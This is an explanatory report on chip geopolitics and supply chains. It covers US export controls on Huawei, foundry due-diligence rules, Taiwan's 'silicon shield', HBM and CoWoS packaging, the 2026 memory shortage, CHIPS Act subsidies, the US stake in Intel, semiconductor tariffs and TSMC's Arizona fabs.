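When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies needed a licence to supply it. TSMC could keep supplying Huawei without one because its chips came from Taiwan and had too little American content to fall under US law. Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, was TSMC's second-largest customer after Apple and accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue.

BIS closed this gap on 15 May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule. A foreign factory that used certain American equipment, as TSMC's did, now needed a US licence to make chips to Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and had 120 days to deliver chips already in production. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, so in August BIS widened the rule to cover almost any chip made with American tools that Huawei would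 buy or use. TSMC's shipments to Huawei ended in mid-September.

Huawei stockpiled chips during the grace period, but they would eventually run out. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, although part of the drop came from selling its Honor phone brand. TSMC suffered little because other customers took over Huawei's capacity, and TSMC's 2020 revenue rose by 31% in dollar terms.

The order worked so quickly because TSMC could replace Huawei as a customer but could not replace its American machines, spare parts and design software. The United States therefore did not need a Taiwanese law to enforce the cut-off. In June 2025, Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list, so Taiwanese companies now also need their government's permission to supply them.

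### The dies made for Sophgo

TSMC could refuse Huawei's orders only if it recognised them. In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese designer linked to Bitmain, which sells cryptocurrency-mining machines. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, but the dies were for Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

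Huawei obtained millions of these dies from TSMC through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024, according to an August 2026 letter from John Moolenaar, chair of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had put the number at more than two million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C contains two such dies, so two million would be enough for a million processors before packaging losses. Moolenaar said in an earlier letter, described in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2025), that the evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea, not China.

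The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which explains how such an order can get past a foundry. The foundry receives a design file that does not readily show how fast the finished chip will run, and the contract may forbid the foundry to analyse it. The customer can also collect the dies unpackaged and have another company combine them into a more powerful product. The official warning sign at the time was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, so a designer could order a die just under the transistor threshold and misstate its performance.

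### Presuming that advanced chips are controlled

The new rule took effect in January 2025, and foundries had to comply from the end of that month. It reversed the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that any logic chip made on a process of 16/14 nm or below is a controlled AI chip, unless the foundry can show otherwise. BIS chose this test because a foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can check the number of transistors with the company that packages the chip. There were three ways to overcome the presumption:

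- The designer is on BIS's approved list, or qualifies as "authorised" because it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no parent company in an arms-embargoed country, and lets the foundry report on it to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside the arms-embargoed countries and certifies that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a second approved list certifies the same thing.

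For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. An H100 has 80 billion, so Nvidia has to rely on its status as an approved designer. The first list of approved designers named 33 companies, mostly large American ones, including Nvidia, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Tesla. Companies with a parent in China cannot join the list, because BIS thinks they could face heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

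Foundries must also vet each authorised designer with a questionnaire and send BIS quarterly reports on which chips they made for it and how many they sold. Since April 2026, a designer that relies on this status has also had to apply for the approved list, and its temporary status lapses after 180 days. Foundries do most of the paperwork because there are so few of them. BIS can monitor many designers through their records, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

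Doubts about whether the foundry rule was still in force began in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, another late Biden-era regulation. The foundry rule presumed that a chip was controlled, and the Diffusion Rule required a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world. Without the licence requirement, Alper reported for Reuters, it was unclear whether TSMC could ship unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China without the checks. Moolenaar asked BIS to confirm that TSMC could not. A letter from senators on the Senate Banking Committee cited a June 2026 Politico report that the Commerce Department had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers.

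BIS changed the rule in November 2026, in the same regulation that restricted remote access to chips. Certificates from foundries and packaging companies no longer help if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in China or another country of concern, or in one of the five countries, including Singapore, that BIS brought under its chip licensing at the same time. Approval is the only option left for these designers (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a shell company in Southeast Asia, keeping each die below the transistor limit and ordering the chips from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

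The burden falls mainly on small designers. According to 이, they were the main users of the certificates because they lacked approval. A genuine start-up in Singapore with an ordinary 20-billion-transistor chip must now get onto the approved list, or its foundry must get a licence. Korean manufacturers fear losing such customers.

A list of countries also leaves a gap, since a shell company can move to a country that isn't on it. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese firms use shell companies to evade the foundries' checks, and BIS has allowed for this by letting the commerce secretary add more countries. The control is still much stronger than in 2023, because an evader now has to hide who owns the company as well as lie about the chip's speed.

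### The silicon shield

The idea that chips protect Taiwan from attack is older than the AI boom. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2000, and President Tsai Ing-wen used it in 2021. The argument is that China would lose by attacking, because it needs Taiwan's fabs and a war would destroy or disable them, and because other countries need the fabs enough to defend the island.

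China depends heavily on foreign chips. It imported about $385 billion worth in 2024, more than it spent on crude oil, and many of those chips came from Taiwan. But its direct business with TSMC has shrunk, from about 20% of TSMC's revenue in 2019 to about 9% in 2025. Those figures understate the dependence, since Chinese manufacturers also put TSMC-made chips from Qualcomm, AMD and MediaTek into phones and computers. Even so, each US control that keeps TSMC from supplying China also reduces what China would lose if TSMC's factories stopped. China's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than TSMC, and a government willing to accept the deaths and military losses of an invasion might accept a chip shortage too.

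The claim that war would disable the fabs is better supported. The fabs need constant power, and Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy and stores only enough natural gas for about two weeks. They also need Japanese chemicals, American software and regular visits from ASML's engineers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make its factories inoperable because they depend on real-time connections with suppliers abroad. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could switch off the EUV machines remotely.

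A blockade is a harder case for the argument. Chinese ships could stop fuel deliveries without damaging the fabs, then let deliveries resume once Taiwan made concessions. The fabs would be idle in the meantime, and China could threaten the rest of the world with a longer stoppage.

*Broken Nest*, a 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, perhaps with a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically. The United States would help evacuate the engineers. McKinney and Harris argued that the US military could no longer count on defeating an invasion, so China had to believe that even a successful one would bring economic disaster.

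Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of destroying the factories. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that there was no need for it, since China could not run them without foreign suppliers. The defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the following year that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing them up. Chen's objection is the stronger one, because if an invasion would stop the fabs anyway, the threat adds little to what China already expects to lose, and carrying it out would deprive Taiwan of the industry it would need for its own recovery. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism because China might doubt that a government would carry out the threat against its own people, but such a mechanism could destroy the factories by mistake.

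The expectation that others would defend Taiwan for its chips is the weakest part of the argument. Lyle Goldstein is an analyst at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), he argues that guarding TSMC's plants in Taiwan "cannot constitute a rationale for US military intervention". He thinks the United States should not risk war with a nuclear power for interests that are secondary to most Americans. He welcomes TSMC's investment in the United States but warns that it may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection.

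Many people in Taiwan fear that once the United States can make its own advanced chips, it will have less reason to defend the island. TSMC's factories abroad reduce America's need for chips made in Taiwan. But they may also strengthen its interest in defending Taiwan, because they give American companies and politicians a stake in TSMC, which still develops its technology there. America's need for Taiwan's chips should fall further as the foreign plants expand and become able to work without support from Taiwan, which they cannot yet do.

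Deterrence depends on what China expects the United States to do, so Beijing could still fear intervention even if Goldstein is right about what American interests require. The bigger problem is that two parts of the argument conflict. If war would quickly disable the fabs, American forces arriving afterwards could not save them. Chips therefore give the United States a strong reason to prevent a war but a much weaker reason to join one. Its other reasons for defending Taiwan, such as the island's position between Japan and the Philippines and the credibility of American promises to allies, do not depend on TSMC. The United States sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan during the 1996 crisis, when TSMC was still a small company.

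### What a blockade or war would cost

Estimates of the economic damage vary widely because they count different things. In 2022 the Rhodium Group, a research firm, studied a blockade of Taiwan, and the Institute for Economics and Peace did the same in 2023. Also in 2023, Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, gave the Senate an estimate for a halt in TSMC's production alone. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics modelled both a blockade and a war.

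| Estimate | Event | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | More than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output, in the first year |
| Avril Haines | TSMC stops production | $600 billion to $1 trillion a year for several years |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | 5% of world output in the first year |
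| Bloomberg Economics | War involving the United States | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in the first year |

The Rhodium figure is based on a blockade that stops Taiwan's trade, and leaves out sanctions, military escalation and financial panic. Up to $1.6 trillion of it is yearly revenue that companies would lose without Taiwanese chips. Revenue is a poor measure of economic damage, because the same chip can count once in the sales of a component maker and again in those of a carmaker. But a shortage can also cost far more than the price of the missing chips, since a carmaker that lacks one cheap chip may be unable to deliver the car.

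Bloomberg's war scenario assumes that Taiwan's chip supply stops, trade between China and the American side collapses and financial markets fall sharply. Taiwan's economy shrinks by 40%, China's by almost 17% and the United States' by almost 7%. Much of this loss would remain even if every fab had a duplicate elsewhere, because China trades so much with the rest of the world.

All these estimates predate most of the AI boom. TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than half its total for 2022, and data centres now under construction depend on its chips. A halt in production would therefore probably do more damage than the estimates suggest, at least to the United States.

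### Keeping the newest processes at home

Taiwan's government wants TSMC to expand abroad without moving its best technology there. For years it expected overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. In November 2025 a deputy science minister described a stricter standard, "N-2", under which they must stay two generations behind. Earlier that year the legislature had required government approval for large investments abroad and allowed officials to refuse them on national security grounds.

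Taiwan also restricts the transfer of chipmaking knowledge. It lists chip processes of 14 nm and below as core national technologies. Under a 2022 law, anyone who steals such technology for a foreign power faces up to 12 years in prison. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people, including former and current TSMC employees, over the theft of secrets about the 2 nm process.

For now, TSMC has economic reasons to start new processes in Taiwan, and would probably do so even without the policy. It develops them near its research centre in Hsinchu, where the engineers who designed a process can help the factory fix its first problems. Production abroad also costs more, and SETN reports that the early stages of both the overseas plants and the 2 nm process are reducing TSMC's profit margin.

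The "N-2" rule limits how advanced TSMC's overseas processes can be, but not how many chips it can make with them. If 2 nm, 3 nm and 5 nm count as successive generations, TSMC may make chips abroad on the 5 nm family, which includes the 4 nm process used for the H100. Designers of AI chips often use a process at least one generation behind the newest, because their large dies need a low defect rate. Much of the world's AI chip production could therefore move abroad even if Taiwan kept every new process at home. TSMC's plant in Arizona already makes processors for Nvidia, although these have needed advanced packaging in Taiwan.

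## High-bandwidth memory and chip packaging

A processor becomes a usable AI chip only after a packaging plant has joined it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so processors made in Arizona have had to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging. Both the memory and the packaging have been scarce throughout 2026. HBM is even scarcer for Chinese chip designers because the United States has required a licence to send it to China since December 2024.

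### How HBM is built

An HBM stack is made of DRAM dies, which store each bit as an electric charge. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into each die and fills them with copper so that signals can travel vertically through the silicon. Machines then grind the back of the wafer until it is thinner than a sheet of paper, which exposes the ends of the copper. The manufacturer stacks eight, twelve or sixteen dies on a base die, which controls the flow of data to and from the processor, and joins each die to the next with tiny solder bumps. The finished stack is less than a millimetre high.

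HBM is fast mainly because it has so many data connections. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, has 1,024 of them, each carrying at least 9.2 billion bits a second, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). That comes to about 1,178 GB a second (1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8, since a byte has eight bits). An ordinary server memory module has 64 data connections and delivers around 50 GB a second. HBM4, the newest generation, doubles HBM3E's connections to 2,048.

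Stacking also makes HBM hard to produce, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance of working, about 89% of the stacks will work (0.99¹² ≈ 0.89). At 95% per layer, only about 54% will.

### How packaging joins memory to the processor

An H100 with five stacks needs more than 5,000 data connections between memory and processor, far more than an ordinary circuit board could fit into the space. TSMC therefore places the dies side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that carries very fine wiring. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It attaches the processors and memory stacks to a wafer of interposers, cuts the wafer into separate units, and mounts each unit on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the server. Nvidia's recent chips use a newer version, in which small silicon bridges carry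 the finest wiring where two dies meet and a cheaper material makes up the rest of the interposer.

A packaging mistake can waste a good processor and several good memory stacks. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, puts TSMC's packaging yield above 98%. A competitor with a 90% yield would ruin one set of expensive parts in ten, so customers have reason to wait for TSMC even when others have spare capacity.

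### Why memory limits a running model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the processor has to multiply its current data by the model's active weights, meaning the weights that the model uses for that token. The processor can hold only a tiny fraction of them itself, so it reads them from HBM again every time. For a single user, this sets a ceiling:

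tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

Suppose a model has 100 GB of active weights and runs on a chip that reads 4.8 TB a second, as Nvidia's H200 does. The chip can produce at most 48 tokens a second (4,800 ÷ 100). If the same processor had the H100's slower memory, which reads about 3.35 TB a second, the limit would be 33 tokens a second, but the TPP score would be the same.

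Providers raise the total by batching, which means serving many users at once. The processor reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token, so ten users could each receive 48 tokens a second, or 480 in total. With enough users, arithmetic becomes the limit. If each weight takes one byte, the model has 100 billion weights, and each token needs about 200 billion operations (one multiplication and one addition per weight). At 1,979 trillion operations a second, the processor could produce about 9,900 tokens a second, a limit it would reach with about 206 users.

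The chip usually runs short of memory before it has enough users to keep the processor fully busy. Besides the weights, it stores intermediate results for each user's conversation, called the KV cache, and rereads them for every token. Users cannot share these results. If each user's cache takes up 1 GB, about 40 users fit beside the weights in the H200's 141 GB. The chip then reads 140 GB at each step, so it generates about 34 tokens a second for each user and about 1,370 in total, roughly a seventh of what the processor could handle.

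These ceilings apply to one chip that produces one token per user from each reading of the weights. Splitting the model across eight chips gives up to eight times the bandwidth. A small model can also predict several tokens ahead, which the large model can then check in one reading. Batching helps less with models that use only some of their weights for each token, because different users' tokens use different weights.

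### Who makes HBM and who packages it

| Company | HBM revenue, first quarter of 2026 | HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | All DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 58% | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 20.6% |

The HBM shares for the two Korean companies are Counterpoint Research figures reported by Kwon (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Micron's HBM shares come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. The DRAM shares are TrendForce figures reported by Park (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

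The order among the three can change quickly. Samsung began shipping HBM4 in February 2026, while SK hynix had to delay mass production until the third quarter because of trouble with the chip's data signals. According to Kwon, the investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung then overtook SK hynix, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion. These figures are rough because Bernstein derived them from South Korea's regional export statistics.

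TSMC's lead is larger in packaging. It will have capacity for an estimated 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026 and plans to reach 260,000 by 2028 (AsiaAI.FYI, *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage*, 2026). Nvidia and Apple take most of its advanced manufacturing and packaging capacity, according to supply chain sources (Chen, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026). Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS capacity in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall (Yang, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, 2026).

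Customers can have their chips packaged elsewhere. Intel sells a rival technology called EMIB, which also uses silicon bridges, and specialist packaging companies that work with TSMC are expanding, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). New packaging lines are also much quicker to set up than new fabs. Their equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Packaging is therefore a weaker chokepoint than EUV lithography or HBM. China also has companies that can package AI processors.

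### The 2026 shortage

HBM and ordinary memory compete for the same factories. Micron has said that HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. So when manufacturers switch production to HBM, the supply of memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers falls by much more than the supply of HBM rises.

DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments grew by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price therefore rose to about four and a half times its earlier level (4.69 ÷ 1.04). *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that SK hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue that quarter and that the company has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers.

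Bernstein's estimates put HBM at only about an eighth of the $128 billion that Samsung and SK hynix earned from DRAM in the quarter. Cloud companies have also been buying huge amounts of ordinary server memory, and high prices for it weaken the incentive to make more HBM. SK hynix moved some capacity back to ordinary DRAM while its HBM4 was late.

Forecasts of memory supply disagree. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, according to Park. These forecasts could both be right if the manufacturers are reserving their output for customers with long-term contracts and leaving less for everyone else. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that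 the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that buys memory chips and sells modules, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to catch up before late 2028. Module makers face the tightest supply because they depend on what the large customers leave.

Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the shortage could also turn into a glut. Memory manufacturers have often built factories during a boom and opened them after demand had slowed. Prices for NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, already fell in November.

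### The December 2024 control on HBM

Until the end of 2024, a Chinese designer could legally buy HBM from South Korea and mount it beside a Chinese processor. BIS ended this with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which companies had to follow from 31 December. BIS said that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM and that it wanted to slow Chinese efforts to produce such chips domestically.

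The rule measures "memory bandwidth density", which is a stack's bandwidth in GB a second divided by its area in square millimetres. Anything above 2 needs a licence. An HBM3E stack delivering 1,178 GB a second from about 110 square millimetres has a density of nearly 11, while ordinary memory chips are well below 1. All the HBM in production at the time was above the limit. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth because a designer could otherwise get the same speed by using more, smaller stacks.

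A figure of 3.3 also appears in some accounts, including The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*. It comes from a licence exception for less powerful stacks, which lets some American and allied companies have their chips packaged in China.

The US export control on HBM covers South Korean chips through the foreign direct product rule, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. A control on the US manufacturer Micron alone would have sent Chinese customers to its Korean competitors.

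The rule also made it harder for China to produce HBM. Earlier restrictions on chipmaking equipment defined advanced DRAM by the spacing of its circuits, so a factory could make HBM by stacking older dies without falling under the restrictions. BIS replaced this test with limits on memory cell size and on how much memory fits into a given area, which a stack of older dies can exceed.

### Stockpiles and CXMT

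In August 2024, months before the ban, Reuters reported that Huawei, the search company Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in anticipation. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that China had obtained about 13 million stacks, most of them from Samsung. That would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use eight stacks each.

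Some of these stacks arrived after the ban, according to SemiAnalysis. The ban covers only HBM that is not packaged with a processor. Once the two are packaged together, only the limits on processors apply, and a weak processor falls below them. SemiAnalysis reported that buyers had imported HBM attached to simple chips with solder weak enough for them to remove it.

A stockpile delays the effect of an export control, but the memory in it becomes outdated. Much of the stockpiled HBM was HBM2E, two generations older than HBM3E, so a processor that uses it runs large models more slowly even if it calculates quickly. China's longer-term alternative to stockpiling is CXMT, which already makes a tenth of the world's ordinary DRAM. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that the company began producing HBM3E in small quantities in 2026, and describes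 HBM as a key constraint on Chinese AI processors.

Hess (2026) reports in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that CXMT is preparing for larger HBM3E production even though only 20% to 30% of its output works. HardverFokusz.hu, citing Reuters, puts the yield at about 30% for making the dies and 70% for the later steps, or 21% overall. At that rate, CXMT would have to make about 38 dies for every working stack of eight. It could instead sell the good dies as ordinary memory at record prices, which makes each HBM stack very expensive for it.

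CXMT could begin mass production of HBM3E at the end of 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu, or in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. SK hynix did so in March 2024, nearly three years earlier. The real gap may be larger, since HardverFokusz.hu says CXMT's stacks perform more like HBM3, the previous generation. Poor HBM3E would still be an improvement for a chip designer using up old HBM2E, and high prices matter less to a government that wants a domestic supply. CXMT's progress suggests that the control will keep HBM scarce and costly in China for years rather than decades.

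### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea's memory companies also have large factories in China. Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. According to press estimates, Wuxi has produced around 40% of SK hynix's DRAM, and Xi'an a similar share of Samsung's NAND. Although these plants do not make the most advanced products, they regularly need new equipment to keep costs down, and much of that equipment is American.

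The US equipment controls of October 2022 could have stopped these upgrades. BIS first gave the two companies temporary permission, then in 2023 made them "validated end users", which let them bring in approved equipment without separate licences. It withdrew that status in 2025, and since the start of 2026 the companies have needed annual licences, according to Kwon (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]*. In early December they were still waiting for the 2027 licences.

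A factory can take years to earn back the cost of an upgrade, so one-year permission makes planning difficult. Samsung and SK Hynix have responded by buying equipment sooner. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both are raising equipment spending at their Chinese flash plants through 2027 as access to Western equipment becomes less predictable. Samsung told Reuters that it was upgrading in close cooperation with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026).

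Annual licences also give the United States something to bargain with, and it has been pressing both companies to build more factories in the country. SK hynix tried to bargain too. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash plants in Marcy, New York, on condition that Washington let SK hynix ship more American equipment to Dalian. SK hynix wanted income from a larger Dalian plant to help pay for the New York ones. Washington did not grant the licences, and Reuters reported on 4 December 2026 that Solidigm had dropped the plan (The Korea Times, *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say*, 2026).

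A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said that the weaker flash market had also contributed and that the plan might have failed even with the licences. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington needs South Korea's cooperation. In this case, Washington had asked SK hynix to invest more in the United States while holding up the expansion in China that was supposed to help pay for that investment.

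## Subsidies, tariffs and state ownership to build chip plants in the United States

Since 2022, the US government has encouraged dozens of chip projects by offering grants and tax credits, threatening tariffs on imported chips and taking a stake in Intel. The flash plants that Solidigm dropped would have joined these projects. The United States had about 10% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2022, down from around 37% in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

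### Grants and tax credits under the CHIPS Act

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, after pandemic chip shortages had stopped production at car factories. It set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip plants and gave them a tax credit worth 25% of what they spent on buildings and machines. In 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35%. A plant qualifies only if construction begins before 31 December 2026.

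By the end of January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion in grants to 19 companies for 40 projects, and lent another $5.5 billion to two of them. Intel received the largest grant, $7.9 billion. TSMC received $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans, Micron about $6.2 billion in grants and Samsung $4.7 billion. The department pays the grants in stages, as each company completes the milestones in its contract.

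The tax credit can be worth more than the grant. On a $20 billion fab, the credit comes to $7 billion if all the spending qualifies, more than TSMC's grant for three fabs.

Companies that take the money accept limits on their business in China for ten years. They may not raise the capacity of an advanced plant there by more than 5%, or of an older one by more than 10%. They may build a new plant for older chips only if at least 85% of its output goes into products for the Chinese market. The Commerce Department can reclaim the whole grant from a company that breaks these terms. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC, which all have plants in China, took awards.

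President Trump asked Congress in March 2025 to abolish the programme, arguing that tariffs would work better, but Congress kept it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told senators that grants should cover 4% or less of a project's cost. TSMC and Micron brought their grants below that share by promising to invest more, which did not reduce what the government paid. Samsung's grant was still 12.8% of its planned investment, according to the Congressional Research Service, and 12 companies with preliminary agreements had no final award by June 2026.

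### The government's stake in Intel

Intel is the only American company that develops leading-edge processes for making processors. It lost almost $19 billion in 2024, and by 2025 it had delayed its new plant in Ohio from 2026 to 2030.

In August 2025 the Trump administration exchanged Intel's unpaid grants for 9.9% of the company. The government agreed to pay $8.9 billion that it had already promised Intel, made up of the remaining $5.7 billion of its CHIPS Act award and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to secure a supply of advanced military chips. In return for the shares, the government released Intel from the construction milestones in its original contract. The government can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. Intel's finance chief said this option is meant to deter the company from selling its factories.

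By January 2026 Intel's shares traded at more than twice the roughly $20.50 that the government had paid for them. But owning shares does not tie public money to new factories, as the milestones had. Intel's foundry also lacked customers, which are harder to secure with public money than buildings. Intel said in July 2025 that it might cancel the Ohio plant if it could not find more customers, although it was still building there in June 2026.

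### A chip tariff with a large exemption

Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, once the Commerce Department has investigated them. Trump used it on 14 January 2026 to put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. He cited dependence on foreign suppliers as the reason in his proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026).

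Most American buyers do not pay the tariff. It exempts chips for US data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, the public sector and most consumer and industrial uses. In the first half of 2026, companies imported $143.2 billion of processing units and paid almost no tariff on them, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026).

The tariff also applies only to chips within narrow ranges of performance and memory bandwidth (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Nvidia's H200 falls within those ranges. Shortly before the tariff, Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell that chip to China if the government received 25% of the revenue. The chips pass through the United States on their way to China, and importers cannot reclaim the duty when they re-export them. So far the tariff has done more to tax sales to China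 than to protect American factories.

The proclamation describes a broader tariff as a second phase, with relief for companies that invest in American production. In September 2026 the administration was still working on that tariff, and Lutnick said companies that produce in the United States would not pay it but others should expect to (*Lutnick*, The Korea Times, 2026). In November the US government put new tariffs on countries it accuses of overproduction, but left out chips because Section 232 already covers them (안, *Electronic Times*, South Korea, 2026).

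The exemption for data centres is the most valuable one, and the administration has been reviewing it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association estimates that a 25% tariff on data centres would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. It also expects the tariff to lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad roughly $450 billion of planned capacity. The association represents Amazon, Google and Meta, which would pay much of the tariff, so its figures may be high. Still, these companies could not avoid the tariff by buying American chips, because the United States does not yet make enough AI chips.

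### The terms with Taiwan

The threat of a broader tariff gave Washington something to bargain with. On 15 January 2026, the day the first chip tariff took effect, American and Taiwanese representatives signed a memorandum on investment. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would provide credit guarantees for another $250 billion. The United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and promised Taiwan's chipmakers better treatment under Section 232.

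Under the chip terms, a company building plants in the United States may import a limited quantity of chips without paying Section 232 duties. During construction, the limit is 2.5 times the new plants' planned capacity, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Once the plants are complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times their capacity, Focus Taiwan reports.

If TSMC builds an American fab for 20,000 wafers a month, it can import chips from 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction. After the fab opens, the allowance drops to 30,000, but the fab's own 20,000 keeps the tariff-free total at 50,000. To keep all its American sales free of the tariff, TSMC would therefore have to make at least 40% of them in the United States (20,000 ÷ 50,000). The allowance is worth little as long as most chips remain exempt anyway.

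The investment promises are loosely defined. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the memorandum set no deadline for the $250 billion, according to Focus Taiwan. Taipei describes the credit guarantees as "up to" $250 billion and Washington as "at least" that much, as BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand* notes. Lutnick spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Cheng called impossible.

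The promise of better treatment for chips also appears in USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, which describes the wider trade agreement that followed. The general tariff's legal basis has since lapsed, and in July the United States introduced a 10% rate for Taiwan under a different law, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026).

### TSMC's site in Phoenix

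TSMC announced its first Arizona fab on 15 May 2020, the same day BIS cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories. The company planned to spend $12 billion on a plant that would make 20,000 wafers a month from 2024. In December 2022 it added a second fab and raised the total to about $40 billion. TSMC (2022) expected the first fab to begin 4 nm production in 2024 and the second 3 nm production in 2026.

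In July 2023 TSMC postponed the first fab to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. Local construction unions objected when the company proposed bringing workers from Taiwan. That December, TSMC agreed to support a training programme and the unions agreed to accept some foreign specialists. Volume production began in late 2024 after all, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix.

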